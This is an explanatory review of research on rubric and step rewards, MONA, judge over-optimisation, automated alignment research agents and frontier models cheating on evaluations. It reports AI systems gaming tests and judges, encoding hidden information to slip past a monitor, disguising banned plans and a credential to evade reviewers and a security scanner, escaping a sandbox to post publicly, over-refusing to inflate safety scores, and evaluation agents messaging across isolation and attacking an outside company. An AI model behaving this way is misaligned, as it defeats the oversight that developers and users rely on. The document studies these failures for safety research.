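Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged 16 attempts. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, the best rubric method raised scores, in relative terms, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

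A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the rubric methods here use a single overall rating.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rate each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rate each answer against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |
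| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about eight points to the plain rating, and together they added twelve. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a rubric or a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, worked less well than criteria written for each question.

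HealthBench is scored with rubrics, so the test favours a model that learned to satisfy rubrics. The same judge model scored answers in training and evaluation, so any habit it scored highly in training would raise the test score too. The gain on multiple-choice questions is smaller but harder to explain this way.

Writing good criteria takes skill. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 training tasks, most of them business writing and scheduling. Before using a criterion, the expert edited a sample response so that the correct verdict changed, then checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, but the judge counted "his heart" as a violation, so the expert rewrote the criterion. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on these criteria raised the share of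 criteria it met on new tasks by 15.5 percentage points and its scores on two outside benchmarks by 8.4 and 10.1 points. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so independent replication would be useful.

Expert criteria also help with judging long attempts. When Gupta and Chandwani gave three model judges criteria written by experienced engineers, agreement between the judges rose from 0.46 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges that agree can still make the same mistake, and this study did not train a model on their scores.

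### Rubrics for the steps of a long task

The rubrics in these training experiments mostly score a finished response. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead applies rubrics to each step an agent takes in tasks such as online shopping and simulated household chores. When a small untrained model was sampled on these tasks, 96.5% of its attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. Yet human annotators and a model judge found that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts were still informative, for example because they completed part of the task.

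Before training, a language model writes three kinds of criteria for each type of task. Evidence criteria reward finding relevant information, execution criteria reward completing a necessary part of the task, and invalidity criteria penalise commands that the environment can't carry out. During training, the system compares these criteria with what the environment returns after each action, without using a model to judge the steps. An agent therefore can't raise its score through persuasion, but a useful step that the criteria don't mention earns nothing.

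The reward for a step has two parts. The first pays for every criterion the step meets, and the second pays only for criteria that no earlier step in the attempt has met:

step reward = (1 − λ) × all criteria met now + λ × criteria met for the first time

Penalties count only in the first part. Suppose an agent has to cool an apple and put it on a table. If picking up the apple is worth 0.2 and λ is 0.5, the first pick-up earns 0.2. If the agent puts the apple down and picks it up again, the second pick-up earns 0.1, but without the second part it would earn the full 0.2 again.

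ProCredit also rewards progress within an attempt, but it does so by rerunning the final tests, so an agent that looks in the right cupboard earns nothing until something changes. An evidence criterion can reward the search itself. Zhang and colleagues report that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, their method raised shopping scores by 6.0% to 12.6% over competing methods. On household cleaning tasks, their 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for GRPO and 97.6% for a method that assigns credit by looking back over finished attempts.

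### Approval that ignores later results

TRCA adds its step rewards to a final outcome score, so an early step still gets credit for a high score that it helped to obtain dishonestly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their method, whose full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a plan or sending a command.
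2. An overseer scores the step's immediate result and estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer doesn't wait to see what happens.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to that score alone.
4. The agent continues, and each later step gets its own score. Those scores never change the credit for earlier steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. MONA credits it with only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training teaches it only those whose steps look promising to the overseer.

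In the first experiment, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then code that has to pass them. A judge scores whether the tests are correct but ignores how much of the problem they cover. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and the code then earns 0.6, while trivially easy tests also earn 0.9 and the code then earns 1.0. Ordinary training reinforces the easy tests because their total is 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the judge's score, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favour the easy tests.

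The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and scored well on them, but its code did badly on a better, hidden set. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of how often ordinary coding agents would cheat.

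In the second experiment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant, it wrote favourably about a small gap between income and spending, while for an English applicant with identical finances, it called the gap a concern. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

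The monitor may not have caused the hidden code. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone as its code, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment better supports the claim that rewarding later results can teach covert coordination between steps than the claim that penalties cause models to hide it.

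The third experiment uses a small grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Agents trained on distant rewards learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Agents trained using MONA with accurate approval learned the intended behaviour. With inaccurate approval, the agent sometimes failed at the task unless training also counted rewards a few steps ahead, but counting rewards too many steps ahead brought the cheating back. Even with very inaccurate approval, the researchers found an intermediate number of steps that worked.

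The approval must not depend on what the agent's action leads to. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task, the trained model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy. Step rewards estimated by continuing the run, like the advantages Jia and colleagues analyse, therefore lack MONA's protection.

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward, because training ignores ways of earning it that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and top players at first took for a blunder. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that detects the test inputs and prints stored answers. In early 2025, the researchers considered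 MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

### Over-optimising a learned judge

Scoring every step in a group of 32 attempts, each with 200 steps, takes 6,400 approvals for one task in one round. The overseer will therefore usually be a model, and the AI being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provides the classic measurements. Collecting enough human opinions would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" judge instead. They trained smaller judges on its preferences, then optimised a language model against each smaller judge while tracking the gold judge's score. The smaller judge's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell.

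Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. If the model writes n answers and the small judge picks the best, the gold score follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

For reinforcement learning, the curve is R = d × (α − β × log d). In both this curve and the one for picking the best of n answers, α reflects how useful the judge is at first and β how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and the highest gold score, 1. Picking the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a score of 0.75, so the extra searching makes the chosen answer worse.

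Larger judges and more training data raised the peak gold score, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Larger policies did not exploit a given judge noticeably more. A penalty for moving away from the original model only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

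The newest measurements show the same problem with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had, and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' verdicts. Every 25 training rounds, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met were rejected by all three panel members.

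| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, so a judge's initial error rate greatly understates how much of the later progress will be false. Constant generosity can't explain this pattern because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a constant bias shifts a judge's scores but can't make them rise while a better judge's scores fall.

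On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. The panel can be wrong, but it agreed with human graders about as much as they agreed with each other.

Weak and strong judges made similar mistakes. The most common was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, such as one that gave the dose of a drug but not how often to take it. Splitting such criteria would help, but Mehta and colleagues warn that very small criteria can give partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong.

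Mahmoud and colleagues found that even training with a stronger judge made answers less accurate, less concise and less relevant, though more complete. When they asked strong judges to compare answers, the judges preferred the model trained with the stronger judge if they used the rubric, but preferred the original model if they didn't. Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so adding more claims raises the score, and no criterion in these datasets had a negative weight.

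Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on primary-school mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The training used the verdicts of judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that were accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution was correct until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

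Using the correct answers as the reward, with the same training recipe, raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points. When judges provided the reward, none of the 12 combinations of model and judge gained more than four points on average at any stage. The smaller model did not improve detectably even with correct answers, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers late in training, but even a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of them. The experiments used small models and few runs, and Wang could not fully separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap between judge and policy.

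Developers have several partial defences. Using a stronger judge has the most evidence behind it, although it costs more. Rubric Dropout hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the list the model optimises keeps changing. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without it. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

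### Rejecting a plan before it runs

The best argument for judging the approach is that an overseer can reject a bad plan before it does damage. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that an agent trained to earn money discovers ransomware. A score based on profit would reward the attack. A scanner might catch the malicious code, but if training also penalises being caught, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent gets no credit for the profit that follows from sending the code, or for evading the scanner after compressing it.

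This protection depends on the overseer's judgement when approving a step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is, and that asking the agent to explain its steps can make this worse. An outcome score based on a sound measurement, such as how fast a program runs, is better in this respect because a persuasive explanation doesn't change the measurement.

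Judgement also limits an agent to methods that the judge can recognise as good. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can optimise measured power use and area, but feedback on each step would require detailed expert knowledge. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, an overseer who approved only of steps towards the goal would have sent the robots into the same dead ends. Such mistakes are hard to notice because nobody sees the results of rejected plans.

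How much caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed trial does. Suppose an overseer can't tell which of 100 unfamiliar plans are safe. Ninety-five would save two hours each, and five would each destroy data that takes 100 hours to restore. Approving them all would save 190 hours but lose 500, so rejecting them all is better. On a disposable copy of the system, the five failures would do almost no harm. Developers could then run every plan and judge each by its result, provided that the score depends on whether the data survived.

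## Research agents given one metric to improve

Several research teams have given AI agents a scientific problem and a few days to raise a single score that measures success. The agents use the score to guide their search and may train smaller models as part of the work, but their own weights stay fixed. These studies therefore show how agents behave when asked to raise one score, but not how training on that score would change them.

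### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels produced by a weak one, some of which are wrong. They want to find a training method that lets the strong model outperform the weak one.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents search for such methods. The agents' score was performance gap recovered:

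PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 65%, then PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. PGR is 0 if the student matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

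The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. With the accuracies in the example, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, including the computing for their experiments.

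The agents had advantages besides skill. Even at ten hours a day, the two people would have worked only 140 hours between them. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a large, cheap search works on this problem than that an agent does better research than a person hour for hour.

Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that inspect a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. When nine agents started without these suggestions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and made slower progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their final score was still almost three times the human baseline. More detailed guidance did harm in development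 runs, where a fixed sequence of steps led agents to run full experiments before using small tests to check whether an idea made sense.

People could understand the methods the agents found. One method, which scored 0.75, checked whether the teacher had given the same label to examples that the strong model treated as similar. If it had, the label was more likely to be right. The method trained the student on the half of the examples that scored best on this and related checks. Wen and colleagues expect that optimising only for outcomes will eventually produce methods that are much harder to verify.

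### How well the methods transferred

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects selection. Performance on tasks the agents hadn't used in the search is a better check. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, adjusting only the settings.

The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline on code. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. Luck alone can't explain a score of 0.94 on a new task, but how well a method transfers depends on which of the model's abilities it uses.

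The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems. It raised the score on a held-out test by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* presents this as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic also describes the method tested as the most effective one. But Wen and colleagues say it was a different method, with a PGR of 0.78. That method combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences, and Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had measured these preferences in only one simple way, by asking the model to answer A or B. The trial suggests that methods that work on small models may not work on large ones, but nobody has reported how the winning method, with its PGR of 0.97, performs at that scale.

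### Raising the score without solving the problem

Some agents found ways to get the right labels without learning anything from the weak teacher. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. On code, agents either worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right, or ran the programs. The accuracy gains from these shortcuts are real, but they don't help answer the original question, because a person supervising a more capable AI may not have a common answer to look up or a program to run.

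Other agents exploited the scoring system. They could deduce some of the hidden labels by comparing the scores of nearly identical submissions. An agent could also train the same method with many random seeds, keep the model that happened to score best, and use it to train the next one. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents did the same things but used their submissions more carefully.

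None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they fixed one, the agents found others. This was one reason they ran the main search on chat preferences, where shortcuts were harder to find. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries.

Testing on unfamiliar data missed shortcuts that still worked on that data. For mathematics, the researchers tested methods on problems from a different competition, which should expose a method that had learned peculiarities of the first set. But a method that picks the most common answer passes both tests if that answer is usually right in both sets. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching on several kinds of task at once and testing the result on entirely new ones. A method that works by running programs, for example, can't be used to predict which chatbot reply people prefer.

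Agents can also follow a poor metric without cheating. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that could change training settings but not how the results were evaluated. Reporting several metrics, explaining why each one mattered and having people check the work between runs all helped, but the agent never questioned the metric it was optimising.

### Reading the logs as well as the score

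Suppose a good method fails because the learning rate is too high. An evolutionary search that uses only the PGR may drop the whole line of research. An agent that reads the training log can see that the updates grew out of control, lower the learning rate and rerun the experiment.

Wen and colleagues report that agents working this way did better than evolutionary search in their development runs, but they describe the finding as preliminary and did not test it at full scale. However, evolutionary search can keep low-scoring ideas, as AlphaEvolve does.

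Looking beyond the score also helped in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*. Progress stalled until the researchers added agents to review and fix the code and another to criticise the work. The code-fixing agent corrected 14 hidden bugs on its first pass, including one that would have run an eight-processor job on a single processor for more than ten hours. The researchers credit the new agents with the later gains, but they added them one after another, which makes it hard to rule out other causes.

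In both cases, the best method was still the one with the best final number. The agents used the logs and reviews only to choose what to try next, so a search can use detailed process feedback even when outcomes are the only measure of success.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

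- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a description of it before seeing any results. Once another model had approved the code, the agent could train the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

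For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 50%, but one that closes 90%, 50% and 10% scores 36%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

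The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. To check whether the models had really improved, Chen and colleagues tested them on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Models trained with the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents difficult conversations and another rates the target's worst behaviour, and the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison.

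Using several benchmarks was important because methods optimised for one could fail on others. The longer online version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes a team that optimised a single benchmark for hidden instructions. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). In a larger experiment with jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a different benchmark, and their winning methods did no better on average than the untrained model on tests the teams hadn't seen. Some methods also scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, but a separate check caught them.

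Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean better behaviour in the audits. These are the audit ratings for methods at different places in the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer:

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
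| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved almost all of the improvement. Those ranked higher may have scored better by exploiting details of the benchmarks, or their further gains may have been too small for these audits to detect. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

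All ten winning methods also made instruction-following worse, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be chance on its own, but ten out of ten is much harder to explain that way, even though some comparisons share the same untrained model. The researchers had rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following, but their test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic acknowledges that the methods may have damaged other abilities nobody measured, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning.

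A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. But the monitor was itself a Claude model, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

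### The comparison with 28 researchers

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team implemented and scored. After the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours, their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human approach closed 20%, according to Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*.

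Chen and colleagues write that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The agents could see their scores and try again, but the people never learned how their ideas had performed. On three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities, and a second try might have fixed some of those problems.

The agents also had far more chances to win, with roughly 150 scored methods per failure against about four human ideas. Even if every entry had the same chance of being the best, the agents would win on any given failure 97% of the time, and on all seven about four times in five. Their seven wins are therefore weak evidence that their individual ideas are better. The wins are stronger evidence for the division of labour that Chen and colleagues propose, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.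 An hour of an agent's time cost about $4 in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour.

Runs that began with a human proposal did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different proposals didn't help either, because within about 20 methods their work was no more varied than that of teams that had started from a single idea. In the April study, varied starting points had helped a lot. It isn't clear why the results differed, since the problems, models and instructions were all different. Anthropic suggested after the April study that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, and the August result fits that view for problems with a good metric.

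In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released model closed 72%. But here the agent was optimising the audit itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The ten failures are also a small part of what a company's full safety training has to cover.

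### When people can't check the result

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research is most dangerous where its results are hard to supervise. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if reasonable experts might disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise because people reliably recognise a good result even if they can't define one, but the dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

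Deciding whether a very capable AI is safe to release is such a task. Researchers can't safely release it to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how well these results predict the new system's behaviour. In most sciences, researchers find mistakes in such judgements through later experiments, but here they might not discover a mistake until the system causes a catastrophe.

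AI agents could make these mistakes harder to find, even without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent makes equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. At first, they catch half of all errors. Training the agent on their approval mostly removes the obvious errors. Once these are gone, the work looks much better, but reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors that remain. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no person would make, and produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

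Combining the evidence is also difficult. If ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their errors are independent, the chance that they all miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Agents with the same weights and training are more likely to share such assumptions.

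Bowkis and colleagues are arguing about future systems and don't measure how often such errors occur. Human researchers also make correlated mistakes and write to please reviewers, so it is uncertain how much agents would differ from them. Still, the argument identifies a weakness in using agents to improve safety scores. Chen and colleagues consider their problem comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance, instead of open-ended human judgement, decide whether a method works. This protects the search, but the benchmarks may not cover the right behaviour, and a model that passes them may still behave badly in use.

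Bowkis and colleagues cite performance gap recovered as a metric that people designed and agents now optimise. They expect agents to design such metrics themselves later. A subtle flaw in an agent-designed metric would then affect every study that tried to improve scores on it.

### Research questions without a metric

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions to answer instead of a metric to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, asked an agent to answer each one, and had people who had written those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tables of numbers was built to handle. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 to spend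 on model use, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented computers, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few ways to detect unusual data, failed, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. The reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

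The agents regularly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, although both had spent less than half of their model budget. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and their final papers were careful but contributed little.

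Judging by their criticisms, the AI reviewers might be able to score open-ended research during training. However, both papers were bad, so the reviews can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject almost everything. One of the review tools also recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

Two case studies can show that a problem exists and, because the researchers read the logs, suggest how it arises, but they can't show how common it is. If agents could answer half of all such questions, they would still fail on both questions in a quarter of studies like this one. The same failures appeared in two pilot runs on the same questions, and most recurred when GPT-5.6 Sol tried the second question with different software. This makes a fault in one model or tool a less likely explanation, but the evidence still comes from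 only two questions.

The grading was also open to bias. The graders were co-authors of the study, had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They have released the reviews, along with the logs and paper for the question that is now public, so others can check that part of the judgement.

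The two rejections also don't prove that having a metric makes the difference. The August study used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the model's ability doesn't explain the contrast. But the agents in that study worked in teams, made about 150 scored attempts at each problem and had to improve existing models rather than write an original paper. The question about unusual data could also have had a score, such as how often a detector is right on real examples. Giving the same agents that question with and without such a score would test how much of their difficulty came from having to decide for themselves what counted as success.

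## How frontier systems behave when only the score counts

Detected cheating was rare in Anthropic's August study, and none of it affected the reported results. But when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that its score depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

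| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A made-up example shows how the same attempts can produce such different results. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at four-hour tasks and 20 at sixteen-hour tasks, and cheats more on the longer ones.

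| | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 12 | 4 |
| Cheating | 4 | 12 |
| Honest failures | 4 | 4 |
| Success rate if cheating fails | 60% | 20% |
| Success rate without the cheating attempts | 75% | 50% |
| Success rate if cheating succeeds | 80% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 5.7 hours, assuming it falls steadily with each doubling of task length. Excluding the cheating attempts raises that length to 16 hours, but leaves only eight attempts at the long tasks. If cheating counts as success, the model does equally well at both lengths, so we can't estimate from the data where its success rate would fall to 50%.

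When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the middle estimate extends beyond five working years. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so both higher estimates are far longer than most of the tasks.

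Each calculation measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed. This understates its ability if it also cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as on the others. That is doubtful because an agent has most to gain from cheating when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing score by any means.

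METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so even the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

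An evaluator can publish all three estimates and let readers choose between them, but a training algorithm gets only one reward per attempt and treats undetected cheating as success.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out of the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

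In one test, the model entered a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal Slack channel, but the competition's instructions were to submit publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, then submitted its work on GitHub. The submission contained a real improvement, which other entrants used in later records. Judged only on training steps, this attempt would have scored highly.

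In another case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past it. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to avoid the scanner.

Only the second case looks much like score-seeking. Posting to GitHub didn't improve the model's training method, and the model seems to have been unusually persistent in following the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long attempts. Training the model to remember them helped it behave as intended for longer. Forgetting may therefore explain some of the violations, but not the disguised credential, because the model was deliberately evading a control.

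OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also added a monitor that reads the whole attempt as it happens, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The monitor judges the model's approach, but OpenAI describes it as a safeguard during use and doesn't mention using its verdicts as a reward.

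To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no figures. It judged the missed actions to be minor. In one, the model tried without good reason to connect to computing resources that belonged to other employees. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

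### An attack to learn about the scorer

Less than two weeks before that post, OpenAI had started a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a "highly-persistent internal model", which may or may not be the one in OpenAI's July post.

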